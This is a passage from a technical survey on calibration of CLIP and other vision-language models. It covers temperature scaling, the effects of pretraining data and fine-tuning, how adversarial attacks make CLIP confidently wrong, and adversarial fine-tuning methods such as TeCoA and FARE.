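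LeVine and colleagues also plotted ECE against temperature for two of the models. The best values of $T$ were around 1.55 for one and 1.35 for the other, and varied little between datasets and prompts. Values above 1 mean the models were overconfident. Setting $T = 1.55$ would lower the 99.3% confidence in the earlier dog example only to 96%. For the ResNet-50 trained on YFCC15M, a temperature fitted on ImageNet still leaves a calibration error of 7.6%, while fitting on each test dataset reduces it to 2.6%.

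OpenAI trained none of the nine models. Minderer and colleagues had mainly studied OpenAI's own models, so the two conclusions were about different models.

### How pretraining data changes the answer

*A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) compares 51 zero-shot CLIP models with 32 CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet and 127 ImageNet classifiers trained without language. The zero-shot models were trained on either WIT, OpenAI's collection of 400 million image-text pairs, or LAION datasets of 80 million to 2 billion pairs.

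The test images came from ImageNet and six related datasets that contain different kinds of images but use all or some of ImageNet's classes. ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs collected by ImageNet's original procedure. ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions, and ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings. ImageNet-A contains photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. ObjectNet contains other photographs of objects, and ImageNet-Vid-Robust contains video frames.

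On a plot of calibration error against accuracy, models trained on WIT and models trained on LAION tended to form separate clusters. Models trained on different amounts of LAION data could also have similar accuracy but quite different calibration. Models trained on the 80-million-pair LAION subset were much worse calibrated than ordinary ImageNet classifiers. Minderer and colleagues' favourable conclusion about CLIP's calibration therefore holds for OpenAI's models but not for CLIP models in general.

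In an extended version of the survey, Tu and colleagues raised the number of zero-shot models to 84 and published average errors for some of them:

| Image encoder | Pretraining data | Accuracy | ECE, default | ECE, after temperature scaling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B/16 | WIT (OpenAI) | 59% | 6% | 6% |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 61% | 13% | 5% |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 64% | 13% | 5% |
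| ViT-B/16 | CommonPool-L | 43% | 6% | 7% |
| ViT-B/16 | CommonPool-L, filtered | 53% | 11% | 7% |
| ViT-L/14 | WIT (OpenAI) | 72% | 6% | 5% |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 68% | 17% | 6% |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 72% | 11% | 4% |
| ViT-L/14 | CommonPool-XL | 72% | 3% | 4% |
| ViT-L/14 | CommonPool-XL, filtered | 75% | 8% | 3% |

WIT and LAION-400M are about the same size, but at the default temperature the LAION models have two to three times the calibration error of OpenAI's models, which were trained on WIT. After temperature scaling, the errors of the two groups are within a percentage point of each other. OpenAI's models hardly change, so their default temperature was already close to the best one for these images. The dispute over whether CLIP is well calibrated was therefore mostly about whether its default temperature suits the test images.

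The filtered CommonPool rows also show that training data that improves accuracy can worsen default calibration. CommonPool is a large web collection, and its filtered versions keep the image-text pairs that an existing CLIP model scores highly. Filtering raised accuracy by 10 points for the smaller encoder and 3 for the larger one, and raised default ECE by 5 points for both. Temperature scaling removed the difference in ECE.

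These patterns across finished models do not isolate a cause. Filtering changes the number of training pairs as well as their quality. Models from different projects can also differ in training length, batch size and image augmentation, and each row is a single training run. The effect of dataset size is uneven. Moving from LAION-400M to LAION-2B lowers the larger encoder's default error from 17% to 11% but leaves the smaller encoder's at 13%.

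Minderer and colleagues trained BiT, a family of ResNets, on varying numbers of images while holding the number of training steps constant, and calibration did not change significantly. In released BiT models, ECE after temperature scaling was 1.85% with 1.3 million pretraining images, 1.82% with 12.8 million and 1.85% with 300 million. However, BiT models also train on ImageNet's labels before the test, which may erase differences that would remain in a zero-shot model.

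CLIP's measured calibration also depends on the test dataset, so results from a single dataset can mislead. *Robust Calibration of Large Vision-Language Adapters* (Murugesan, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder on 11 datasets. The average ECE was 5.0%, but it ranged from 1.9% on ImageNet to 14.4% on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images on which CLIP's accuracy was only 24%. *Bridging the Confidence Gap* reports a similar average ECE, 5.4%, for a CLIP model with the same accuracy.

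Prompts had a smaller effect. Tu and colleagues tried seven sets of prompts on OpenAI's ViT-B/16, including several written by language models. ECE was between 5% and 7% by default, and 6% for every set after temperature scaling. The prompts written by language models often improved accuracy by a point but did not improve calibration.

ECE percentages from different surveys are hard to compare directly. The ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-400M has a default ECE of 6.3% in LeVine and colleagues' table and 13% in Tu and colleagues', mainly because the test images differ. The choice of bins also makes comparison harder. Across BiT models, Minderer and colleagues found that ECE either rose or fell almost linearly with classification error, depending on the number of bins.

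### How far one temperature carries

Before temperature scaling, zero-shot CLIP models are not consistently better calibrated than other classifiers. Tu and colleagues fitted a temperature for every model on half of ImageNet's validation images. After scaling, zero-shot CLIP models were better calibrated than ImageNet classifiers and fine-tuned CLIP models of similar accuracy. This was true for both ECE and NLL, on the other half of the validation images and on the shifted datasets. On ImageNet-A, the temperature fitted on ImageNet reduced the calibration error of CLIP models but did not clearly reduce that of the others.

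Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision-Language Models*, tested the limits of this transfer with 35 vision-language models. After temperature scaling on ImageNet, their average ECE was 5%, compared with 15% for ImageNet classifiers, whose ECE had risen. A temperature fitted on CIFAR-10's ten classes still reduced ECE considerably on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, which have different classes. A temperature fitted on broad categories such as "bag" also helped with narrow ones such as "backpack", although fitting on the narrow categories themselves worked somewhat better.

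Calibration error levelled off once the temperature was fitted on 40 to 50 labelled images, even for ImageNet, where most of the 1,000 classes then have no example. This makes sense if CLIP's main fault is a single badly chosen number, the temperature, since a few dozen answers are enough to estimate whether a model is too confident overall. The same study also fitted the temperature on synthetic images, one per class, which an image generator made from a language model's descriptions of the classes. On four subsets of ImageNet-Sketch, this reduced average ECE from 17% to 7%.

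A temperature fitted on ImageNet plausibly transfers widely for CLIP because CLIP was not trained on any of the test sets, ImageNet included. An ImageNet classifier has trained on images very like the ones used to fit its temperature, so its confidence on them is a poor guide to its confidence on sketches. The surveys are consistent with this explanation but do not test it.

The transfer results on sketches and cartoons are also little evidence that a temperature will keep the model calibrated under attack. The shifted images are unusual, but nobody used the gradients of the model under test to alter them. Even ImageNet-A (short for ImageNet-Adversarial) contains ordinary photographs, selected because a different network misclassified them. An attacker chooses changes that move the model's similarities towards a wrong class, which can raise confidence in the wrong answer while destroying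 accuracy.

### SigLIP and other newer designs

SigLIP, a successor to CLIP from Google, has a different training objective. CLIP learns to pick the right text out of a batch, whereas SigLIP treats every image-text pair as a separate yes-or-no question. *BiCLIP* (2026) gives its score for an image and the text of class $k$ as

$$s_k = a\,(v \cdot t_k) + b,$$

where training adjusts both the scale $a$ and the bias $b$. A sigmoid function turns each score into the probability that this one pair matches. These probabilities need not add up to one across classes, so to classify an image, users normally put the scores through a softmax instead. The bias is the same for every class and cancels out. SigLIP's confidence then depends on the scale alone, which training had fitted together with the bias for a different question.

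Some uses of uncertainty require converting SigLIP's scores with a softmax. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026) tested a method that returns a set of possible classes by adding up class probabilities. The sets contained an average of 568 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes with SigLIP's raw sigmoid scores and about five with the softmax.

SigLIP's calibration after the softmax is similar to CLIP's. In Tu and colleagues' extended survey, the base and large SigLIP models had default errors of 8% and 7%, which fell to 5% and 4% after temperature scaling. The comparable OpenAI models had errors of 6% and 5% after scaling. The survey's summary table lists SigLIP as weak on calibration, but the survey's measurements do not support this. *Language as a Label* (2025) found SigLIP worse calibrated than OpenCLIP and MetaCLIP 2, a more recent CLIP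 model, on a small dataset of human postures, but it applied the same temperature to all the models. The two results are consistent if SigLIP needs its own temperature.

Scaling with a single temperature does not calibrate every model well. ViTamin, which has a redesigned image encoder, was the most accurate large model in Tu and colleagues' comparison, at 79%, but its ECE was 21% before scaling and 17% after. The ECE of BLIP-2, which connects an image encoder to a language model, fell from 14% to 8%. A user cannot infer good calibration from a model's high accuracy or its resemblance to CLIP.

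Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that three recent classifiers without zero-shot ability (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) were underconfident on ImageNet. ConvNeXt had 86.2% accuracy and an ECE of 9.4%, which temperature scaling cut to 1.6%. Shifted images reduce accuracy more than confidence, so these underconfident models looked better calibrated as the shift grew more severe. Temperature scaling fitted on ImageNet then made calibration worse under heavy corruption, raising EVA's ECE by 1.8 and 3.4 points at the two highest of five corruption levels. The finding that a temperature fitted on ImageNet transfers easily to harder images therefore applies to CLIP-like models but not to image classifiers generally.

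### What ordinary fine-tuning does to calibration

Fine-tuning on labelled images usually makes CLIP more accurate but tends to raise its calibration error. In Tu and colleagues' extended survey, calibration error rose on every test set. The original paper reports a decrease, but under a heading that describes a trade-off between calibration and accuracy, so this is probably a mistake. Temperature scaling undoes the increase for LP-FT, which trains a new final layer before training the rest of the network, and for WiSE-FT, which averages the old and new weights, but not for FLYP, which fine-tunes with CLIP's own image-text objective.

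A large gain in accuracy can be worth a small loss of calibration, depending on how the model is used. Minderer and colleagues considered a system that refuses to answer when confidence is low. They compared two BiT models, one with a classification error 8 points lower and the other with an ECE 0.9 points lower. The more accurate model had the lower total penalty as long as the system rejected no more than 70% of images.

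Murugesan and colleagues looked for the mechanism in lighter forms of adaptation, which leave CLIP's encoders frozen. Prompt learning replaces the words around the class name with adjustable numbers, and adapters add a small trainable component on top of the embeddings. They trained each method on 16 labelled images per ImageNet class and tested it on ImageNet-V2, -Sketch, -A and -R. With the ViT-B/16 encoder, zero-shot CLIP had an average accuracy of 57.2% and an ECE of 4.8%. CoOp, a prompt-learning method, had an accuracy of 58.4% and an ECE of 6.6%. TaskRes, an adapter, had an accuracy of 58.0% and an ECE of 7.5%.

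Murugesan and colleagues attribute the adapted models' miscalibration to the range of the logits, the difference between the largest and smallest logit for an image. Earlier work had blamed the norm, the overall magnitude of the logit vector. Murugesan and colleagues point out that adding the same positive number to every logit, when all are positive, increases the norm but leaves every softmax probability unchanged. Multiplying the logits by a number above 1 increases both the range and the confidence. Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the probability of the correct class rises, even after the answer is right, so training keeps widening the range. In their measurements, the adapted models had smaller norms than zero-shot CLIP but wider ranges.

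Their remedy rescales the adapted logits $l$ for each image to the range that zero-shot CLIP gives for the same image. Writing $R$ for the range and $l^{\mathrm{ZS}}$ for the zero-shot logits, this amounts to temperature scaling with a separate temperature for every image:

$$T = \frac{R(l)}{R(l^{\mathrm{ZS}})}.$$

It needs no labels and leaves the predicted class unchanged. CoOp's ECE fell from 6.6% to 4.9%, almost back to the zero-shot level, and TaskRes's fell from 7.5% to 6.2%. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between models, because only the confidence changed. But a narrower range can also worsen calibration. With a ResNet-50 encoder, halving the zero-shot range raised CoOp's ECE from 7.8% to 24.4%, because the model became far too unsure of its answers.

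The range is only a partial explanation. Similarities of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20 have the same range as 0.30, 0.30 and 0.20, but CLIP's confidence is 99% in the first case and 50% in the second. Some of the increase in ECE also reflects lost accuracy. Accuracy on the shifted datasets dropped from 57.2% to 50.6% with CLIP-Adapter and to 25.9% with Tip-Adapter, which suggests that Tip-Adapter's training went wrong. Tu and colleagues, by contrast, found that CoOp and Tip-Adapter kept CLIP well calibrated, so the harm to calibration seems to depend on the training set-up.

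Fine-tuning can also target accuracy and calibration together. *Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2023) introduces a method, CaRot, and a theorem to justify it. According to the theorem, classification error and calibration error on shifted images share an upper bound whose two main terms depend only on data like the training images. One term is the model's calibration error on those data, and the other grows as the smallest singular value of the covariance matrix of the model's input features shrinks.

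That singular value measures how much the features vary along their direction of least variation. If it is close to zero, some features can be predicted almost entirely from the others on the training images. The model then learns little from training about how to classify images where that relationship doesn't hold, as may happen with a sketch or a cartoon. CaRot therefore adds a constraint to CLIP's image-text objective to raise the smallest singular value. To keep calibration error low, it also trains the model to match the softer predictions of a running average of its own earlier weights.

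CaRot reduces an upper bound on the errors, which does not guarantee that the errors themselves will fall, so the case for it depends on experiments. The researchers fine-tuned a CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet and tested it on ImageNet-V2, -R, -A, -Sketch and ObjectNet. CaRot's average accuracy was 1.51 percentage points higher than that of the best existing fine-tuning methods, and its average ECE was 1.23 points lower. It also did better than the alternatives on images with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, such as blur and noise. The gains are small, but they show that higher accuracy does not require the loss of calibration seen in ordinary fine-tuning.

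## Measurements under attack: what adversarial images do to confidence

Adversarial images are a harder test of CLIP's confidence than sketches or cartoons. Researchers studied the link between attacks and confidence for several years in ordinary image classifiers, which have a fixed list of classes, before Lu and colleagues measured it in CLIP.

### Ordinary image classifiers

In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested whether a classifier's confidence is least reliable on the images that are easiest to attack. For each original test image in CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, they used the CW attack to find the smallest change that altered the classifier's answer, measured by the $\ell_2$ norm (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values). They then sorted each test set by the size of this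 change and divided it into ten equal groups.

The networks had accuracies of 91.4% on CIFAR-10, 79.2% on CIFAR-100 and 77.7% on ImageNet. Accuracy and confidence both rose from the most easily attacked group of images to the least, and confidence exceeded accuracy in every group. The gap was generally widest among the easily attacked images, while ECE was close to zero among those that needed the largest changes. ImageNet followed this trend, except that its most easily attacked images were relatively well calibrated. Qin and colleagues suggest that a larger training set and less overfitting may explain this.

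If a tiny change to an image can flip its predicted class, the image lies close to the boundary between two classes, so a good classifier should have low confidence in its prediction. The networks often had high confidence on such images. When Qin and colleagues trained the same network several times, the predicted probabilities also varied most between runs for easily attacked images. They used these findings to improve calibration by softening the training labels. When confidence exceeded accuracy for a group of validation images, they lowered the target probability of the correct class for the matching group of training images.

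All the confidence values in that analysis come from unaltered images, and the attack only measured each image's distance from the boundary. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2020) deals with confidence on the attacked images. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) describes the method as training a network to give full probability to the correct class on an unaltered image and equal probabilities to all classes on an adversarial one. With ten classes, an attacked image should get a confidence of about 10%. The network does not have to classify the attacked image correctly, because a system can reject it for its low confidence, as *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) points out. Since this defence relies on confidence, a fair test has to include attacks that look for high-confidence errors.

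Grabinski and colleagues examined whether standard adversarial training also changes confidence. They collected 71 robust models from RobustBench, a public ranking of classifiers by their accuracy under attack, and trained an ordinary counterpart for each architecture. They then compared the two groups on unaltered images, under PGD and under Square Attack, which makes random changes until the label flips. On CIFAR-10, the average calibration errors were:

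| Images | ECE, ordinary models | ECE, robust models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| Attacked with PGD | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Attacked with Square Attack | 0.66 | 0.21 |

The figure of 0.67 on unaltered images is too high for ECE as most papers compute it. Qin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was right 91.4% of the time, and an overconfident model with that accuracy cannot have an ECE above 0.09, because its confidence cannot exceed 100%. Grabinski and colleagues' definition raises the gaps between confidence and accuracy to an adjustable power. A high power gives the largest gaps most of the weight, which may explain the numbers. The table is therefore useful for comparing the two groups, but not for comparing these models with CLIP.

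Grabinski and colleagues, whose paper has "over-confident" in its title, define overconfidence as a model's average confidence on its wrong answers. By that definition, a perfectly calibrated model that always reports 0.8 and is right 80% of the time has an overconfidence of 0.8. If it always reported 0.5 instead, with the same accuracy, its overconfidence would fall to 0.5 but its calibration would be much worse. Robust models consistently had lower overconfidence than ordinary ones, but Grabinski and colleagues note that these models were not always better calibrated, especially on unaltered images.

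Under PGD, the ordinary models were more confident when they were wrong than when they were right, so rejecting their least confident answers would have tended to remove correct ones first. The robust models did better, and their confidence could help detect errors. But on attacks unlike those used in training, their confidence was about as poor at detecting errors as that of the ordinary models.

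Besides adversarial training, many of the robust models had extra training data that their counterparts did not get. Confidence also depended on architecture, and two designs had unusually low confidence with or without adversarial training. One of them rescales its features and final-layer weights to a fixed length, much as CLIP rescales its embeddings. CLIP then divides its similarities by 0.01, which restores the high confidence.

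### CLIP becomes more certain as it becomes less accurate

Lu and colleagues compared CLIP's predictive uncertainty, measured by entropy, on unaltered and attacked images from 16 datasets. They used the PGD, CW and AutoAttack tests described earlier, with a budget of 1/255. Entropy fell on most of the datasets under all three attacks, although researchers usually expect it to rise as images become harder to classify. The size of the fall depended on the dataset and the attack. The team's fine-tuning method, UCAT, aims to correct this problem.

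Accuracy collapsed on every dataset. These six cover the range from two classes to 1,000:

| Dataset | Classes | Unaltered | PGD | CW | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PCAM | 2 | 52.08% | 0.06% | 0.04% | 0.12% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 88.03% | 9.57% | 9.91% | 2.54% |
| STL10 | 10 | 97.03% | 23.64% | 26.01% | 3.18% |
| Oxford Pets | 37 | 87.41% | 0.64% | 0.87% | 0.03% |
| Food101 | 101 | 83.89% | 0.34% | 0.51% | 0.03% |
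| ImageNet | 1,000 | 59.15% | 0.48% | 1.10% | 0.04% |

Another table in the paper lists the AutoAttack figures under PGD, so the differences between the three attacks are less certain than the collapse.

Without an attack, CLIP scores 52% on PCAM, a set of tissue images classified by whether they show a tumour, which is barely better than random guessing. Under attack, its accuracy falls to about 0.1%. Scrambling the images would leave accuracy near 50%, so the attack must be pushing nearly every image to the wrong class. AutoAttack likewise reduces CLIP's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 2.5%, where random guessing would score 10%. CLIP can be as confident in a wrong answer caused by an attack as in a correct one.

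Entropy can be translated into a minimum confidence. If the entropy of the class probabilities is $H$, then

$$\text{confidence} \ge e^{-H},$$

because no class has a probability above the confidence, so every $-\log p_k$ in the entropy is at least $-\log(\text{confidence})$. The same bound holds for averages over many images. A mean entropy of 0.5, for example, implies a mean confidence of at least 61%. CLIP's average accuracy under PGD was 3.46%, so at that entropy its ECE would be at least 0.57.

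The surveys of unaltered images allow a rough estimate of CLIP's ECE under attack. OpenAI's models had an average ECE of 5% to 6%, and this version's average accuracy on the 16 unaltered datasets was 64%, so its mean confidence on them was probably around 60% or 70%. If an attack leaves that confidence unchanged while accuracy drops to about 3%, ECE is well above 50%. Confidence usually rises when entropy falls, which would make the error larger.

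Entropy changes on different datasets are not directly comparable, because the highest possible entropy is 0.69 on PCAM and 6.91 on ImageNet. A fall of 0.5 would remove most of the possible uncertainty on PCAM but only a small part of it on ImageNet.

Suppose a hospital or a content filter sends CLIP's most uncertain answers to a person, using an entropy threshold chosen on unaltered images. When an attack lowers entropy, a larger share of attacked images than of unaltered ones will tend to skip human review, even though nearly all of CLIP's answers on attacked images are wrong.

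### How an attack on accuracy raises confidence

PGD normally tries to increase the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. Confidence does not appear in this goal, but the attack raises it as a side effect. To see how, write $s_k$ for the similarity between the image and the text of class $k$, and $\tau$ for the temperature. The loss changes with each similarity at the rate

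$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_k} = \frac{p_k - \mathbf{1}[k = y]}{\tau}.$$

For a wrong class, this rate is positive and proportional to the class's current probability. At a temperature of 0.01, the closest wrong class often has nearly all the probability not assigned to the correct class, so raising its similarity helps the attack most. For the correct class, the rate is negative, so lowering its similarity also helps the attack.

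The image is misclassified once the rival overtakes the correct class, but the loss has no upper limit and keeps growing as $p_y$ shrinks. The loss also becomes more sensitive to the correct class's similarity score, with a rate of change that approaches its maximum size, $1/\tau$, as $p_y$ approaches zero. PGD's steps stay the same size throughout. A 100-step attack therefore keeps widening the wrong class's lead until it exhausts the budget or can find no further improvement. The CW loss has a similar effect because it is the lead of the highest-scoring wrong class over the correct one.

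Here is what happens to an image of a dog that CLIP finds hard to tell from a wolf:

| Stage | Dog | Wolf | Fox | Confidence at temperature 0.01 | Entropy at 0.01 | Entropy at 0.07 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered image | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.73 (dog) | 0.58 | 1.01 |
| At the boundary | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.20 | 0.50 (tie) | 0.70 | 1.01 |
| End of the attack | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.993 (wolf) | 0.04 | 0.95 |

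CLIP's predictions are most uncertain at the decision boundary, but the attack continues past it. By the end, CLIP assigns "wolf" a higher probability than it originally assigned "dog". Entropy also falls at a higher temperature of 0.07, but only from 1.01 to 0.95, so the near-certainty of the final prediction comes from the lower temperature.

The same shift of 0.03 in each similarity can also make CLIP less certain. In the earlier dog example, dog started 0.05 ahead of wolf, and the shift put wolf ahead by 0.01. Confidence fell from 0.993 to 0.73, and entropy rose from 0.04 to 0.58. With two classes, entropy depends on the size of the lead, not on which class has it, so an attack lowers entropy if it puts the wrong class further ahead than the right class was at the start.

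Images that CLIP misclassifies even before an attack, about 41% of them on ImageNet, make a fall more likely. An attack that also alters these images doesn't need to cross a decision boundary first, so it can increase the wrong class's lead from the start.

Lu and colleagues measured the falls in entropy and accuracy, but the explanation through similarities is an inference from the loss and the softmax formula. It fits the accuracies far below random guessing, which show that the attacks push images towards wrong classes. A more direct test would record the top class's lead on each image before and after the attack, and check whether entropy falls mainly where that lead has grown.

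For the same reason, entropy need not fall under every attack. An attack that stops at the first wrong answer leaves the image near the boundary, where the two leading classes are almost tied. Qin and colleagues' search for the smallest successful change ends there, as does Square Attack if it stops when the label flips. A small budget can also leave an image near the boundary if its top class started with a large lead. Adversarial fine-tuning could also keep entropy from falling by limiting how far an attack can move the similarities. When there are many classes, an attack may raise the scores of several wrong ones together, which spreads out the probability. A paper that reports uncertainty under attack should therefore state when the attack stops, as well as its budget and loss.

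An attacker may also target the confidence itself. Obadinma and colleagues showed that small changes to an image can badly distort a classifier's confidence without changing its predicted label. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) found that the confidence scores of four generative vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text, can also be manipulated. Robust accuracy does not measure this effect because the answers stay the same, so a model could keep all its accuracy under a standard attack and still have unreliable confidence scores.

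### When extreme confidence looks like robustness

Very high confidence can also cause the opposite evaluation error, making a model look robust by hiding the gradients that PGD follows, as Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 example showed. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, found the same problem in text classifiers and measured how much of the apparent robustness disappears after recalibration.

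One of the models Raina and colleagues tested, a version of the language model DeBERTa, sorts film reviews into positive and negative with 89% accuracy. They divided its logits by a very small temperature, which raised its mean confidence from 97.08% to 99.98% without changing any of its answers, so the sharpened model is exactly as easy to fool as the original. Yet when they ran standard attacks that replace words or alter characters, its accuracy appeared to rise from 17.8% to 54.4% against TextFooler and from 20.1% to 65.6% against DeepWordBug.

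These attacks search for edits that lower the probability of the correct class. If the model reports almost 100% before and after nearly every edit, the attack gets very little information about which edits bring the model closer to an error. Altered reviews that the model misclassifies still exist, but the attack no longer finds them. The effect was much smaller for a third attack, BAE, where accuracy rose only from 31.4% to 37.7%.

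Nobody has to sharpen a model on purpose for this to happen. Raina and colleagues tested an adversarial training method called DDi-AT and found that it produced a mean confidence of 99.97%. They traced this to a step that normalises the gradients during training. When they added the step to ordinary training and to adversarial training with PGD, those models also became extremely confident and appeared to gain robustness:

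| Model | TextFooler | TextFooler, after recalibration | DeepWordBug | DeepWordBug, after recalibration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary model, sharpened | 54.4% | 17.8% | 65.6% | 21.6% |
| Ordinary training with normalised gradients | 47.2% | 18.8% | 59.1% | 21.1% |
| DDi-AT | 56.5% | 18.4% | 66.7% | 22.9% |
| PGD training with normalised gradients | 58.0% | 17.7% | 67.0% | 25.7% |

For the recalibrated columns, Raina and colleagues used ordinary temperature scaling, fitting the temperature on labelled validation texts. They attacked the rescaled model and then tested the original model on the altered texts. This test is fair because any text that fools the rescaled model also fools the original. Most of the apparent gain vanished, although the PGD-trained model still beat the unmodified ordinary model by about 5.6 points against DeepWordBug.

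Extremely low confidence can hide a model's weaknesses too. When Raina and colleagues flattened the probabilities until the two-class model reported almost exactly 50% for every review, its accuracy under the DeepWordBug attack appeared to rise from 20.1% to 32.2%. Ordinary recalibration lowered the figure only to 31.5%. When they searched for the temperature at which the attack worked best, accuracy fell to 22.0%. Good calibration on unaltered inputs and a strong attack can therefore require different temperatures.

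Changing the temperature during training can produce a real gain in robustness, because it changes the weights. Raina and colleagues trained a model at a temperature of 200, which makes the class probabilities more alike, so the network learns to spread its logits further apart. Even after recalibration, accuracy was 26.8% under TextFooler and 35.2% under DeepWordBug, compared with 18.8% and 21.1% for the same training at a temperature of 1. Accuracy on unaltered reviews fell by one point.

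These experiments used text, where an attack chooses among separate edits instead of adjusting pixel values, so the numbers do not carry over to CLIP. CLIP's low temperature doesn't protect the released model, whose accuracy falls almost to zero under attack. The risk is greater when researchers compare fine-tuned versions of CLIP with different levels of confidence, since one version may do better under PGD only because its gradients are harder to follow. Researchers can check for this by generating adversarial images at several temperatures and testing the model on all of them. They should still measure confidence at the model's deployment temperature, because that is the confidence users will see.

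## Controlled experiments: what adversarial fine-tuning gains and costs

Adversarial fine-tuning raises CLIP's average accuracy under attack from almost zero to between 14% and 44%, depending on the method and the attacker's budget. But the model loses accuracy on unaltered images, especially on datasets not used in fine-tuning. Since Mao and colleagues posed the problem in 2022, much of the research has aimed to reduce this loss by keeping the fine-tuned model close to the original CLIP in some respect.

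### Four ways to train a robust image encoder

Write $x'$ for the attacked version of an image $x$, and $v_\theta$ and $v_0$ for the unit-length embeddings from the fine-tuned and the original image encoder. TeCoA, Mao and colleagues' method, applies the ordinary cross-entropy loss to the attacked image:

$$L_{\text{TeCoA}} = -\log\frac{\exp(v_\theta(x')\cdot t_y/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp(v_\theta(x')\cdot t_k/\tau)}.$$

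Training on this loss pulls the attacked image towards the text of its correct class, $t_y$, and away from the texts of the other classes in the fine-tuning dataset.

*Robust CLIP* identifies two weaknesses. TeCoA uses only the class texts of one dataset, so nothing protects an image's relation to other texts. It also ignores the length of the embedding, which can then change arbitrarily. Length doesn't matter for zero-shot classification, but it does for language models that take CLIP's raw embeddings as input. The paper's own method, FARE, avoids both problems by using no texts or labels at all. With $\phi$ for the embeddings before CLIP rescales them to length one, its loss is

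$$L_{\text{FARE}} = \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\|\phi_\theta(x')-\phi_0(x)\|_2^2.$$

The new encoder has to give the attacked image the same embedding that the old encoder gave the unaltered one. If it does, the image's similarity to every text stays the same. *Robust CLIP* also proves that if the match is imperfect, the similarity to any text changes by at most twice the distance between the two embeddings, divided by the length of the longer one.

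This bound gives little information about confidence. Cui and colleagues measured a FARE model on unaltered images from 15 datasets and found a mean squared distance of 0.161 between the unit-length embeddings from before and after fine-tuning, or a distance of about 0.4. That is twice the usual difference in similarity between a matching and a non-matching text. If the change pointed in a random direction among the 512 dimensions, it would move any one similarity by only about 0.018, and most predictions would stay the same. But at a temperature of 0.01, even a shift of 0.018 changes the odds between two classes by a factor of about six.

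PMG-AFT matches predictions instead of embeddings. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, keep TeCoA's loss and add two terms:

$$L_{\text{PMG}} = L_{\text{TeCoA}} + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_\theta(x')\,\|\,P_0(x')\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_\theta(x')\,\|\,P_\theta(x)\big).$$

Here $P$ is a model's list of class probabilities. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)=\sum_k P_k\log(P_k/Q_k)$, is zero when two lists are identical and grows as they differ more. The first added term keeps the new model's predictions on an attacked image close to the original model's predictions on the same image. The second keeps them close to the new model's own predictions on the unaltered image.

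The first term trains the new model to imitate the original model's answer on an attacked image, which is an odd target because the two models are identical when fine-tuning begins. An attack that fools one also fools the other, so the term penalizes any move away from the wrong answer. This problem probably fades as the models diverge, since the attack targets only the new one. Even so, adding the term to TeCoA raised average accuracy on unaltered images from 46.99% to 58.28%, and robust accuracy from 26.96% to 28.44%. Adding the second term as well lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 55.72% but raised robust accuracy to 32.04%.

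Yu, Zhang and Xu (2024), in *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need*, examined which parts of an image CLIP relies on. CLIP's image encoder computes an embedding for each patch of the image before combining them into one. Comparing each patch's embedding with the text embedding of the correct class gives a map of where the evidence for that class lies. In their examples, an attack moved the map's high values from an animal's head to the background or another object, or removed them.

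Their method, TGA-ZSR, adds two penalties to the cross-entropy loss. One compares the fine-tuned model's map for the attacked image with the original model's map for the unaltered image. The other compares the two models' maps for the unaltered image. The maps cover only the correct class, so the penalties do not directly preserve the image's relation to any other text.

### Why accuracy falls on other datasets

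When TeCoA fine-tunes a model on TinyImageNet, its loss depends only on the differences between an image's similarities to the 200 class texts. The differences between 200 text embeddings span at most 199 of the 512 dimensions of ViT-B/32's embedding space. Training can therefore move an image's embedding in the other 313 or more dimensions with little effect on the loss, apart from the effect of rescaling the embedding to length one. The texts for two models of car may differ mainly in those dimensions. ImageNet's 1,000 class texts could span the whole space, but for any one image the softmax gives almost all the weight to a few likely classes.

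The results in *Robust CLIP* fit this explanation. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's ViT-L/14 on ImageNet at a budget of 2/255. With TeCoA, accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images rose from 74.9% to 80.2%, but it fell from 77.9% to 50.1% on Stanford Cars and from 79.2% to 51.8% on a dataset of flowers. With FARE, accuracy stayed above 70% on all three datasets. Across 13 datasets other than ImageNet, average accuracy was 73.1% for the original model, 60.0% for TeCoA and 67.0% for FARE.

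Missing texts can't be the whole explanation, though, because FARE uses no texts and still lost six points. On EuroSAT's satellite images, FARE reduced accuracy from 62.6% to 25.4%, slightly lower than with TeCoA. ImageNet consists mostly of ordinary photographs, so FARE's fine-tuning may never have included anything like a satellite image.

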